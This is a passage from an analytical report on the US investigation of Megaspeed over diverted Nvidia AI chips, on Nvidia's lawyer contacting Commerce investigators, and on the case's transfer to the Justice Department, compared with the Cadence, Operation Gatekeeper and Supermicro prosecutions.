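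The length of any delay is not public, and neither is any example of a blocked request. Such an example would be the most useful thing to find in Commerce's files, because it would show that the instructions changed the investigation and didn't just annoy the investigators. If the call was in August and the instructions came weeks later, they could have applied for only a few months before the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work.

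CBS News' later report *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) alleges a wider pattern. In it, a source says that such cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators turned to the FBI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick denied the allegations, according to International Business Times' *Commerce Investigators Sent Nvidia Cases to FBI After Being Thwarted Within Department* (2026). If the insiders are right, it is harder to believe that the Megaspeed instructions were benign. But the Megaspeed case was not dropped, and complaints about other cases can't establish what happened in this one.

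### When contact becomes improper

The Times noted that it is not necessarily unusual for BIS agents to speak with a company's representatives about matters involving that company. By the paper's account, this contact was unusual because Teter said a top official had permitted it.

The extract Slashdot carried does not identify the procedure that some officials thought Kessler had violated, but several written rules cover related conduct. The Export Control Reform Act generally bars Commerce from publicly disclosing the evidence it gathers in an investigation, unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Ethics rules bar all federal employees from giving any private organization preferential treatment and from letting anyone use nonpublic information to further a private interest.

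These rules bind officials, so they restrict what Kessler and the agents could tell Nvidia but do not stop Nvidia from asking. A private person who asks can still commit a crime, because federal law punishes anyone who corruptly tries to influence or obstruct an agency proceeding. "Corruptly" requires an improper purpose, which prosecutors usually show through something like a bribe, a threat or a lie. No published account of Teter's call and emails alleges any of those.

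The law leaves a wide range of contacts between the routine and the criminal. In a routine contact, agents ask for records and the company's lawyer supplies them, perhaps after negotiating deadlines. A company may also volunteer information about a suspicious customer, which BIS encourages. It may ask what the rules require, such as whether it can keep selling to a particular buyer. BIS can answer that without disclosing anything about an investigation, and it has a formal process for issuing advisory opinions to exporters.

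Asking about the state of a case is more delicate. Defence lawyers often ask whether their own client is under investigation, and agents often decline to answer. A company that asks about an investigation of someone else has a weaker claim to a reply, and replying is riskier for the agents. A suspect who learns what investigators know can move goods, destroy documents or agree on a story with other witnesses. If the smuggled goods are servers that fit on a lorry, a few days' notice could be enough to move them.

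The most delicate approach is to use the name of the agents' superior to gain access to them. This can be proper, since people referred from one office to another routinely mention who referred them. It becomes improper when the name is used to get something the agents would otherwise refuse. The agents may not be able to tell the difference, because the same sentence can be a courtesy or a threat depending on what the superior wants.

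A fair test therefore has to look past the wording of the email to what the company wanted to know, for whose benefit, and whether the agents could refuse without being punished for it. On the last point, the evidence so far is fairly favorable to Nvidia, because the agents did refuse and their superior, by Commerce's account, backed them. That assessment would change if the later instructions were a response to the refusal.

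### Witness, supplier or suspect

Nvidia's role in the case affects what it could reasonably ask. It was clearly Megaspeed's supplier, directly or through server makers. It had also been a witness, in the ordinary sense, since the May 2025 records request, so it knew about the investigation by the time Teter called Kessler.

Federal prosecutors also classify people as "subjects" or "targets." A subject is someone whose conduct falls within the scope of a grand jury's investigation. A target is someone whom substantial evidence links to a crime and whom the prosecutor considers a likely defendant. The Justice Department has since subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, and no official source has said that Nvidia was a subject or target when the emails were sent.

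A careful agent could still have seen Nvidia as a possible subject, given the reported warning to the company after the September 2024 inspection. Anyone seriously investigating where the chips went would eventually have to ask what Nvidia knew. Its lawyer was therefore seeking information about a case in which his own client could have come under investigation. Lawyers normally do this, but it gave agents good reason to keep their distance.

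Teter's testimony points to a role for Nvidia that press reports had not made clear, as a possible channel between Megaspeed, the main suspect, and the office investigating it. Teter had just spoken to Megaspeed's chief executive and its lawyer. The lawyer could have written to BIS directly, but would presumably have received a polite refusal. Nvidia had better access because the Under Secretary took its general counsel's calls. If Teter had obtained an answer, he could have passed it on to Megaspeed. There is no public evidence that he passed anything back, and the agents gave him little to pass on.

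Teter's contact with investigators went well beyond answering a records request. After talking to another company that was under investigation, he asked about the status of that investigation and mentioned the agents' superior. This was poor conduct for a potential witness. Whether it was worse depends mostly on what he and Kessler said on the telephone, and on whether he knew that he was asking for Alice Huang's benefit.

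### Why the agents were alarmed

In August 2025, the agents had an email from a powerful company's lawyer saying that their boss, Kessler, had allowed him to contact them, but they did not have Teter's testimony. They risked defying Kessler if they refused and leaking a live investigation to a company involved in it if they agreed. Forwarding the emails to Kessler was sensible because it put the request to him in writing and made him choose. However, it also let the person they were worried about rule first on whether there was a problem.

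Some officials also worried that the contact could taint the case by allowing a defendant or a reviewer to argue later that improper influence or disclosure had damaged it. Megaspeed's defence lawyers could demand the communications between Kessler and Nvidia and try to make the trial about them. They could suggest that Nvidia's employees had shaped their evidence after learning what the government knew, or that politics had decided who was charged and who was spared. Judges rarely throw out a prosecution on such grounds without proof of real harm to the defendant, but a jury may trust the government's witnesses less.

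Kessler could also become a witness. The Times reported that his discussions with Nvidia could themselves be investigated. Some of its sources, who were among the people whose alarm led to the story, thought he had exposed himself to accusations of undue influence "perhaps inadvertently". They believed he had created a serious problem, but not necessarily that he meant to help Megaspeed.

### Nvidia's and Commerce's explanations

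According to YAC News, Nvidia says Teter contacted Commerce to provide information, understand what the regulations required and help stop illegal shipments. John Rizzo, a company spokesman, said Nvidia had consulted officials to answer their questions.

This describes some of Nvidia's dealings with the government over Megaspeed quite well. Nvidia had records to provide and, by its own account, asked whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off. But the description fits the August contact poorly. Teter testified that he was the one asking questions, and that they were about the investigation. His colleagues had wanted him to find out what was going on. Nothing in the committee's summary of the call or the emails shows him offering the agents evidence about where any chips had gone.

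The claim about understanding regulatory requirements is the most plausible part, because a supplier deciding whether to keep selling to a customer would badly want to know whether the customer was about to face charges. How far this helps Nvidia depends on when it stopped selling, and the accounts of that date now conflict. Nvidia and the two departments have given June 2025 as the date of the ban, but according to the committee's summary, Teter testified to directing the block in October 2025.

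Nvidia may have stopped some sales in June and imposed a full block in October, which would reconcile the dates. If the full block came in October, Megaspeed was still a possible customer when Teter called Kessler. Teter would then have had a proper commercial reason to ask about Megaspeed's legal position, but Nvidia would also have had future sales to protect, and it would have been slow to act after a records request, an end-use check and the detention of Megaspeed's chief executive. If June is right, Nvidia had already decided to stop selling and had much less need for inside information, though it could still have wanted to know whether it could send spare parts.

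Accounts also differ on Teter's reasons for the block. He told the committees that a visit to Malaysia led him to say "Let's block them now", and that Nvidia could not get the access it wanted to check delivered hardware itself, according to Raw Story's *5 explosive admissions from Nvidia lawyer in closed-door hearing transcript* (2026). Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reported that in about August 2026 Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang. He also said that she was "not as important" at the company as she made out. Bloomberg's source for that conversation was one person familiar with it.

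Both reasons could be true, but they would mean different things to an investigator, because bad publicity is only embarrassing, while a customer's refusal to let its supplier see the chips is a warning sign of diversion. If Nvidia had met such a refusal, the White House official would have wanted to know, and a company trying to help the government stop smuggling should have mentioned it first.

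A Commerce spokesman defended the department by saying that BIS "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book" and that enforcement was at an all-time high. The number of other cases BIS brings doesn't show how it treated this one. The unnamed official's account of Kessler's reply is more relevant, and investigators can check it, since the reply should still be in the department's email. Commerce could also publish the later instructions with their dates and author, which would help Kessler more than a spokesman's assurance if the instructions were an ordinary precaution.

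### Kessler's other business with Nvidia

Kessler's job made this kind of problem likely, because the Under Secretary oversees both the BIS branch that handles licences and the one that investigates violations. Nvidia's general counsel would naturally know him through licensing, where the company had billions of dollars at stake.

In August 2025, the month of the emails, BIS was starting to license sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Bardella reports that Teter testified that the White House expected 15 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia considered such a fee unlawful and paid nothing. Jensen Huang discussed fee levels with President Trump, who asked how different percentages would affect sales. Agents could have understood that Nvidia had allies in government far senior to them without knowing these details.

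The relationship between Teter and Kessler was even closer by early 2026, when the government was working out the terms for selling the more powerful H200 to China. Lutnick had made Kessler the point person, and Kessler sent Nvidia roughly ten pages of proposed terms, which its lawyer rejected as unworkable. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter shared the draft security conditions with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and combined their edits into a single position. He then joined a call between US government agencies, at Kessler's request, to present it.

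Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, and a condition that no buyer can meet is of little use. It was stranger for Kessler to have Nvidia's lawyer present Chinese buyers' views in the government's internal discussions. Alibaba, which was helping to edit BIS's conditions through Nvidia, was also Megaspeed's best-documented customer, and BIS agents might have wanted to examine its computing deals.

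All of this came months after the call about Alice Huang, so it is not evidence that Kessler did Nvidia a favour in August 2025. Nothing in the testimony as reported links a licence to the Megaspeed case. Teter probably rang Kessler because he had a question for BIS and Kessler was the person there he knew best. Even so, an official who negotiates with a company while supervising an investigation of its customer needs to be unusually strict about keeping the two apart. Kessler could have ended the conversation by telling Teter that he would not discuss Megaspeed and that Nvidia should not use his name.

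## How and why the case passed to the Justice Department

Commerce agents stopped work on Megaspeed late in 2025 because the Justice Department asked them to, according to the New York Times's unnamed sources. News outlets have called this a halt, a suspension, a pause and a transfer, while the two departments say only that Justice took the lead. A reader who hears that officials "halted" an investigation will assume that someone shut it down, but would probably not be troubled to hear that prosecutors had taken the lead.

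### What the sources call it

A halt means only that work stopped, whether or not it later resumed. A pause means that an agency suspended its own work on a case without closing it. A transfer means that one agency handed the lead to another, though both may still work on the case.

| Source | Words used | What they imply about Commerce's work |
|---|---|---|
| The Times report, in Slashdot's extract | "sudden halt", "abruptly transferred" | It stopped, and the case went elsewhere |
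| Stanciuc | "stopped", "moved", and a request to "pause" | It stopped at Justice's request |
| YAC News | a request to "pause", after which Justice "took over" | Commerce suspended it, then lost the lead |
| Public Trust Tracker | Commerce "pauses its work and the case moves" | The same, at Justice's request |
| The joint statement, from the Department of Justice | Justice "took the lead role" | No mention of any stop |

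The first four rows all go back to the Times, so their agreement is not corroboration. In the fuller version of the story, the Justice Department first asked the Commerce Department to pause, and then the case moved. The headlines merged these two steps. An agency that pauses for prosecutors can still keep the lead, and its agents can continue working for the prosecutors even after it gives up the lead.

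"Halted" may fairly describe what happened to the Commerce agents, but it is wrong for the government's investigation as a whole, which both the Times and the departments say continued at Justice. No source reports that Commerce closed its case, or whether or when the pause ended. In November 2026 the departments described Justice and BIS as "working together" on Megaspeed. BIS agents may therefore be back on the case, though the phrase may also be routine press-release language.

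### Why prosecutors ask an agency to stand down

The government may conduct civil and criminal investigations of the same conduct at the same time, which lawyers call parallel proceedings. The Supreme Court accepted them in *United States v. Kordel* in 1970, but suggested that it might object if officials brought a civil case solely to gather evidence for a prosecution, or didn't tell the defendant that they were considering a prosecution.

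An export case usually starts with BIS agents, who collect sales records and interview people. If they find signs that someone knowingly broke the law, they take the case to prosecutors, including the Justice Department's national security lawyers in Washington. Prosecutors who accept the case can use grand jury subpoenas, search warrants and formal requests to foreign governments for evidence. The BIS agents normally stay on the case to help the prosecutors, and BIS can still impose a civil penalty.

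BIS can give its files to prosecutors, but grand jury secrecy generally prevents prosecutors from giving BIS grand jury material for a civil case without a court order. An agent who helps the grand jury may therefore learn things that the agent's own agency cannot use.

Prosecutors have several reasons to want the civil investigation to wait. Each time a BIS agent interviews a witness, the record may contain a slightly different story, and defence lawyers at a trial can obtain a prosecution witness's earlier statements and use the differences to challenge the testimony. A formal civil charge would also let the company demand evidence from BIS before the grand jury had finished. Even a routine letter to a supplier can reveal what investigators are looking for before prosecutors have searched an office or seized messages.

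Messages are especially valuable because a criminal conviction depends on what the defendant knew. Fortune (2026) described an unrelated chip case in which court records quote a man named Zheng asking for all references to China to be removed from a document because they would attract the US government's attention. Zheng allegedly added that nobody could hold the conversation "as evidence against us." BIS can ask a company to hand over such messages, but a company with something to hide may not comply. Prosecutors can get a warrant to obtain them from the service that stores them.

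Standing down has drawbacks, though. The agency that stops work has the easier case, because it does not have to prove intent or convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt. Its agents also know the chip trade, while new investigators have to learn which server models contain which processors and how sales pass through middlemen. The government generally has five years to bring either a civil or a criminal case under the Export Control Reform Act, so the deadline for the server shipment that reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary in June 2024 would be June 2029. An agency's pause does not by itself suspend the deadline, but the company can agree to extend it, and in a criminal case a court can suspend it for up to three years while prosecutors wait for evidence from abroad.

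### The Cadence settlement

The case of Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that makes chip-design software and hardware, shows how parallel proceedings can work when both reach a result. Between 2015 and 2021, Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary sold design tools to a Chinese military university that had been on the Entity List since February 2015. The university bought under another name. Soon after the listing, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to use that name in English and to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters.

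BIS sent Cadence a subpoena in February 2021, and the Justice Department sent its own in November 2023. Both announced their settlements on 28 July 2025. Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, pay a criminal fine of about $72 million and forfeit about $45 million, roughly what it had received from the sales. BIS imposed a civil penalty of about $95 million for the same conduct. The penalties total about $213 million, but Cadence paid about $140 million because BIS and the Justice Department credited some of the payments against each other.

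It is normal for prosecutors to join an export case after BIS has worked on it for some time, and BIS does not necessarily lose its civil claim when they do. A similar sequence in the Megaspeed case would have looked unremarkable if the email from Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had never become public. The reported pause is harder to compare with the Cadence case, because prosecutors may also have asked BIS to hold back at some stage of that investigation without the public learning of it.

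The Cadence case is a less useful guide to how the Megaspeed case might end. Cadence is an American company with a share price, American executives and plenty of money, so it had strong reasons to settle. Megaspeed is in Singapore and its former chief executive has left. Prosecutors could charge the company and still struggle to bring anyone to court or collect a fine. The US government's most effective option against such a buyer may be to cut off its supply of chips, which doesn't require a conviction. A pause on the civil side could therefore do more harm in the Megaspeed case than it would have in the Cadence case.

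### Two accounts of the handover

The Times's sources said the case was moved quickly to the Justice Department to avoid any risk of compromising the investigation. They said the trouble began in August 2025, when Teter wrote to the agents and mentioned their superior, Jeffrey Kessler.

The joint statement does not mention August. It describes the June 2025 check at Megaspeed and the interview with Alice Huang, then says the Justice Department took the lead "following this enforcement action", without giving a date or reason for the handover.

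"Following" can mean "after" or "as a result of". If the departments meant only that Justice took over after the inspection, their sentence is true whether that happened in July or in December, and it does not conflict with the Times. But they may have meant to offer a rival explanation, in which agents inspected the company, found enough to suggest a crime and passed the case to prosecutors. Calling the inspection an "enforcement action" suggests this second meaning, because it makes the handover sound like the next stage of a process.

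Evidence from the time favours a late handover to the Justice Department. On 9 October 2025 The New York Times described the Commerce inquiry as "active", and Investing.com's summary of the article, *Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (2025), called it ongoing. Four days later, Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce to investigate Megaspeed in a letter published by his office. His letter is weak evidence, because he may not have known what either department was doing. But the Times had more than half a dozen sources, and it would be odd if none of them knew that Commerce no longer had the case.

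This is a problem for both accounts. A handover in late 2025 came four months or more after the June check, so the joint statement leaves out a lot. It also came at least five weeks after Teter's emails, and probably longer, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that officials moved the case "quickly" to protect it. In the meantime, someone at Commerce ordered the investigators to clear contact with Nvidia through Kessler, which would have made little sense if prosecutors had already taken over. The sources may have meant that the transfer was quick once someone decided on it. It may also have taken weeks for word of the emails to reach anyone at Justice who could act.

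The accounts also differ on Commerce's role. The Times reported that the department's work had stopped, while the joint statement describes the department as a partner. Both could be accurate, since the Times account concerns late 2025 and the statement concerns November 2026.

In their statement, published eight days after the Times report, the departments did not deny that Justice had asked for a pause or that Teter's emails had anything to do with the move. This slightly supports the Times report, but officials rarely explain their decisions in a live criminal case, and a denial would have invited questions about the emails. The departments also praised the work of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Attorney General Todd Blanche, so the statement is not a neutral chronology. It is most useful as evidence for the facts it states outright, chiefly that a criminal investigation exists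 and that Justice leads it.

### Whether the emails caused the transfer

The claim that Nvidia's contact led to the transfer is true only if Teter contacted the investigators, the contact alarmed them, officials came to fear that it had tainted the case, and that fear prompted the transfer. Each additional step makes this account less certain.

Nobody seriously disputes the contact any more, since Teter confirmed it in the sworn testimony that the House Foreign Affairs Committee summarized.

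The Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the agents were alarmed. This fits what they did, which was to refuse a meeting and send the emails up to Kessler, though cautious agents might have done the same with any awkward request. Still, the Times's account is easy to believe, and nobody has publicly contradicted it.

The Times based its account of the fear of taint on current and former officials and other people familiar with the incident. The fear was reasonable, because prosecutors have to disclose evidence that helps the defence, including evidence in the files of agents who worked with them. If Kessler's conversation with Teter had affected a decision about whom to pursue, Megaspeed's lawyers could well be entitled to find out.

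Another prosecution shows that the government's dealings with Nvidia can cause trouble in court. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* describes a case in which prosecutors had to decide how to respond to a judge's discovery order, which requires one side to give the other information before trial. Liz Cannon, a former Justice Department supervisor of export cases, suggested that prosecutors might need a Commerce licensing officer to testify that President Trump's comments had not changed the rules at the time. That case involved mixed messages on policy, but nobody alleged interference with the agents. A defence lawyer in the Megaspeed case could raise both the mixed messages and the alleged interference.

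A transfer could reduce the taint but not remove it. It lets prosecutors who do not answer to Kessler make future decisions, interview witnesses again and make new requests for records. It can't change who made the earlier decisions or take back anything Kessler may have told Teter, and the emails remain evidence. Officials could still have thought the transfer worthwhile, because a judge is less likely to punish prosecutors for a mistake they noticed and tried to contain.

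The weakest premise is the last one, that this fear prompted the transfer. It rests on the same unnamed people, and the Times described them as familiar with the incident without saying that any of them made the decision. If Justice asked for the pause, as the Times reported, the motives that matter are those of Justice officials. Sources at Commerce might only have been guessing at those motives or repeating what prosecutors had told them. The explanation also makes the officials who moved the case look good, since it presents them as protecting it. No public document gives a reason for the transfer.

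The move has other plausible explanations, the most ordinary being that the case had become a criminal matter. Agents suspected that Megaspeed had sent a large number of restricted chips to China, and only the Justice Department could prosecute. By June they had interviewed the company's chief executive. Prosecutors might have taken over that autumn even if Teter had never written to anybody.

The Times's October article and Cotton's letter could have hurried the decision. Within a week they turned an obscure inquiry into a political issue, which would have given a department that had been considering a criminal case good reason to decide.

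The suspicion that Alice Huang was a spy could also explain the transfer. According to the chronology in Public Trust Tracker, unnamed sources told the Times that Trump was briefed in October 2025 about Jensen Huang's relationship with a woman whom US officials presumed to be a spy. Trump has said that he still had not heard about it by the following May. If officials did hold that suspicion in October, the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department and leads American counterintelligence, would have wanted to control any investigation that involved her and to stop Commerce agents from approaching people around her. This would account for an abrupt pause, and for the departments' reluctance to explain it, about as well as taint does. However, no published account gives it as the reason for the transfer.

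CBS News reported, and Lutnick denies, that Commerce investigators took Nvidia chip cases to the FBI themselves. The Megaspeed case may have reached the Justice Department by this other route. According to International Business Times, the report relied on four anonymous sources, who said that dozens of investigations had made no progress. Neither outlet identified Megaspeed as one of the cases sent to the FBI. If it was, agents may have moved it because they distrusted Commerce's leadership in general, and Teter's emails may have been one of many grievances.

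The pause is the best evidence of which explanation is right. When a case simply becomes criminal, prosecutors usually want the agents who built it to keep going. Asking them to stop makes more sense if the Justice Department was worried about who supervised them, or about what their questions might reveal to suspects. The pause therefore suggests a concern about taint or counterintelligence rather than a purely routine escalation. However, the delay after August suggests a routine escalation, because officials who thought an email had endangered a case should have acted within days.

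Fear that Nvidia's contact with investigators had tainted the case probably contributed to the transfer. The sources who gave that reason knew about the incident, the timing permits it, and the departments have not denied it. It is much less likely to have been the only reason. The case might have left Commerce even without the emails, since any prosecution would have required the Justice Department. The contact may have had more effect on when the case moved, and on whether Commerce's agents had to stop, than on which department ended up with it.

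### Whether Nvidia wanted the move or gained from it

Even if Teter's emails prompted the transfer, that would not show that Nvidia intended it.

Teter asked for information, but no published evidence shows that Nvidia asked anyone to pause or move the case. The transfer took the investigation away from Kessler, with whom Teter had a working relationship, and gave it to a department that can seek prison sentences. A company that wanted a lenient investigator would have had good reason to leave the case with Kessler.

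The motive is less clear. *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after Teter's interview that he believed Teter was truly unaware of Jensen Huang's affair. Mast has been a harsh critic of Nvidia, so his statement carries some weight. It makes it less likely that Teter knowingly set out to help his boss's girlfriend, though Jensen Huang could have had that aim without telling him. Even then, the aim would have been to learn about the investigation or help her in Singapore. Nobody could have counted on an email that offended the agents to get the case transferred to the Justice Department.

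Nvidia could have benefited from the move even if it did not seek it. Changing investigators takes time, and while Commerce's work was paused, the agents who best understood Nvidia's sales records were presumably not asking questions about them. By early December 2026, about a year after the transfer, no charges against Megaspeed were public. But complicated export cases are slow. Cadence's took more than four years from the first subpoena to the settlement, so a year without charges does not show that the transfer caused a delay.

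On 6 December Blanche said that the Justice Department had "absolutely" no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Jensen Huang and that the company had helped with its investigations, according to ABC News' *Blanche* (2026). Trump had earlier said that the department had done "a pretty good investigation" and felt that Huang was exonerated. But three people told Reuters that there had been no formal investigation of Huang, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026). If they are right, Blanche's remark means much less than it seems to, since the department may have no evidence against Huang simply because it never formally investigated him.

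*Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated' but AG Blanche leaves open* (Ma, 2026) reports that Blanche also said anyone at Nvidia who turned out to have committed a crime would face charges, "whether it's their CEO or someone lower". So the Justice Department has publicly reassured Nvidia but has not promised it immunity. It is also unclear whether the transfer had anything to do with the reassurance, because Trump supported Jensen Huang throughout and Commerce could have issued a similar statement if it had kept the case.

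### Protecting a case and burying one

Whether a transfer protects a case or quietly ends it depends on what the receiving department does. Outsiders may not be able to tell which has happened, because either way the original agents stop work, officials decline to comment and months pass without charges.

Officials who want to protect a case take it away from the people whose involvement caused the problem and make sure others pursue it. They preserve the old files, including the embarrassing ones, and have the original agents brief the new team on what they have found and what they still need. The new prosecutors then issue their own subpoenas. Somebody should also refer the suspicious contact for a separate inquiry, so that the prosecutors do not have to judge Kessler's conduct while investigating Megaspeed.

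Officials who wanted to bury a case would send it to an office with no time or wish to pursue it. The original agents would be unable to help, the new investigators would ask for little, and the five-year limit would approach. Nobody would need to order the case closed, and the people responsible could truthfully say for years that it was under investigation.

Officials can also move a case to protect it, only for the new team to give it low priority. Evidence about why officials moved this case in late 2025 therefore won't settle how much effort prosecutors have put into it since, or the reverse. The Times's description of the motive suggests that officials wanted to protect the case. The existence of a criminal inquiry is consistent with that, but it proves little until it is clear how much work prosecutors did in the months before the scandal broke.

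### The records that would settle it

The most useful document would be the Justice Department's written request for the pause, if one exists. It should show who made the request, when, and whether it covered all of Commerce's work or only certain interviews. It might also give the reason.

The date prosecutors opened their own file would be nearly as useful. If they opened it before Teter's emails in August 2025, the emails cannot be why Justice became involved, though they might still be why it took the lead or asked Commerce to stop. If they opened it in the days after the agents forwarded the emails, that would strongly support the Times's account. If they opened it in late October, after the press coverage and the reported White House briefing, the other explanations would be more plausible.

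BIS should also have a record of how the case moved to the Justice Department. Agents commonly write a memorandum when they refer a case for prosecution, and it would describe the evidence of a crime. A complaint about Kessler, or a note from a Commerce lawyer warning about taint, would suggest a different reason for the move. Investigators should look for both kinds of record, since the agents may have had two reasons and recorded them in different places.

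Nvidia's files could show whether the company wanted the transfer. Investigators would look for messages about which department should handle Megaspeed, and for the date Nvidia learned that the case had moved. If the move surprised Nvidia's executives, it would be hard to argue that they had arranged it. Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, said at its 3 December hearing that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all related documents and correspondence (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

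*'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator is also demanding Commerce's letters to Nvidia. The letters would show what the government had told Nvidia about Megaspeed, which would help in judging the company's claim of ignorance. They are less likely to explain the transfer, because the departments would have discussed that with each other and had no reason to explain it to a witness.

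## The criminal inquiry since the move, and Singapore's own case

The Justice Department leads the criminal investigation of Megaspeed and, by early December 2026, had announced no charges against the company or anyone who worked for it. In a joint statement, the Justice and Commerce departments promised to pursue Megaspeed as far as the law allows for any crimes it may have committed, but they did not allege any. They did not say which prosecutors have the case, whether a grand jury is hearing evidence or whether individuals are under investigation as well as the company. The subpoena to Nvidia is the only specific step by prosecutors that has become public.

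Megaspeed maintains that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). It is also examining its own chip exports (AFP in The New Indian Express, *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal*, 2026) and has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). The audit could show where the missing chips are if outsiders can check it against serial numbers and locations, but it would be of little use if Megaspeed runs it and keeps the results private.

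### What prosecutors have to prove

To convict someone of diverting chips, prosecutors must show that the chips needed a licence for the place or buyer they went to, that nobody had one, and that the defendant acted wilfully. They can establish some of this from BIS's licence records and Nvidia's published chip specifications. The chips' destination and the defendant's state of mind are much harder to prove.

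The usual definition of wilfulness comes from *Bryan v. United States*, a 1998 Supreme Court case about a man who sold guns without a federal licence. Prosecutors had to prove that he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew about the licensing requirement itself. Courts have generally taken the same approach to export crimes. A Megaspeed manager could therefore be guilty without having read the BIS rules, but not merely for being careless about where the servers went.

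Prosecutors usually prove this kind of knowledge through concealment, because people seldom put false labels on goods they believe they can ship legally. That makes wilfulness easier to prove for diversion than for Chinese control. If Megaspeed secretly sent servers to Shanghai, the secrecy would be evidence of wilfulness. If prosecutors instead alleged that Megaspeed was Chinese-controlled, its managers could answer that they had taken legal advice and honestly thought it was Singaporean. Prosecutors might find it harder to show that the people who ran the company knew this mattered legally than to show who they were.

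A conspiracy charge would help if prosecutors struggle to prove where the chips went, because they can charge people for agreeing to export chips unlawfully even if the chips never arrive. They would still need evidence of the agreement, normally messages or a participant's testimony.

Much of that evidence is probably abroad. American agents cannot search a warehouse in Malaysia without that government's permission, and China is unlikely to help them find chips there. An American grand jury cannot compel a foreign citizen living overseas to testify. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and since Singapore does not enforce American export controls, prosecutors would probably have to base a request on fraud. Alice Huang is a resident of Hong Kong, which has had no working extradition arrangement with the United States since 2020.

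Two sources told Reuters that Alice Huang was probably an intelligence asset who shared information rather than a fully trained spy, The Straits Times reported. If some of the evidence about her comes from intelligence agencies, prosecutors may have to choose between revealing it to her lawyers and not using it.

Some useful records should be easy for prosecutors to get, though, because Nvidia and Aivres, the server maker that supplied most of Megaspeed's recorded shipments, are both in California. A subpoena to Aivres could show what Megaspeed told it about who would use the machines and where. If those statements were false and Megaspeed's managers knew it, prosecutors would have a large part of their case without needing evidence from abroad.

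### How Operation Gatekeeper reached charges

On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China, prosecutors revealed a smuggling case they called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, had bought Nvidia chips from Lenovo through a shell company. He told Lenovo that the first batch, 60 circuit boards costing $10.8 million, was for an American user, but the buyer was in Shenzhen, according to court papers described by The Wire China. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty. He and others had exported or tried to export chips worth at least $160 million, and more than $50 million was wired from China to help pay for them, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

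The investigators in Hsu's case found the chips themselves, which nobody has publicly done in the Megaspeed case. BIS agents detained one of Hsu's shipments in Atlanta in February 2025. In May, someone told them about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and two days later they sent in an undercover agent. Agents then quietly removed the chips.

The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken the chips. A person linked to the Hong Kong buyer offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom but wanted the chips inspected first. On 27 May, agents watched on surveillance cameras as a team opened boxes of chips labelled "SANDKYAN", a made-up brand, and compared them with photographs showing Nvidia labels. The money went into a government-controlled account, and when three lorries came to collect the chips the next day, agents intervened.

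The other two defendants are Fanyue Gong, who allegedly directed the relabelling through a group chat of 20 to 30 people, and Benlin Yuan, who allegedly organised the inspectors and agreed that they should be told not to say the goods were going to China. Both pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are true, the labels and the instruction to the inspectors are the kind of evidence that proves wilfulness.

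Hsu pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, about eight months after the Atlanta seizure, and Yuan and Gong were arrested about ten months after it. BIS agents were central to the investigation, and the Justice Department credited their Dallas office when it announced the charges. So prosecutors do not routinely sideline BIS when a chip case becomes criminal.

### How the Supermicro case reached charges

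The second case is closer to Megaspeed in size and geography. On 19 March 2026, prosecutors charged three men over the sale of servers made by the American company Supermicro to customers in China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Agents arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive.

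The servers allegedly passed through a Southeast Asian company, which summaries of the indictment call only "Company-1". Its warehouses contained non-working dummy servers meant to convince inspectors that the real ones had never left. Before a Commerce Department check in December 2025, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and reattach serial-number stickers (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). Fortune reported that, according to prosecutors, cameras filmed Sun doing this. Prosecutors also describe encrypted messages about delivery locations in China and about hiding the scheme from Supermicro's compliance team.

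Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), which cited a court filing of 9 October. Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) put the scheme at $2.5 billion and noted that Liaw denies the charges. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself.

The FBI has not said when its investigation began, so how long it took is unknown. But the charges came only about three months after the December check, which suggests that investigators already had much of their evidence by December.

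The dummy servers also weaken Megaspeed's claim that on-site checks cleared it, because dummies can fool an inspector who counts boxes and reads stickers. Nobody has publicly accused Megaspeed of using them.

### What the Megaspeed case lacks

Investigators in the other two cases could prove their suspicions about particular shipments because they had the goods or film of the deception, messages between the people involved, and defendants they could arrest in the United States. Hsu and Sun have both pleaded guilty and might be able to explain the rest.

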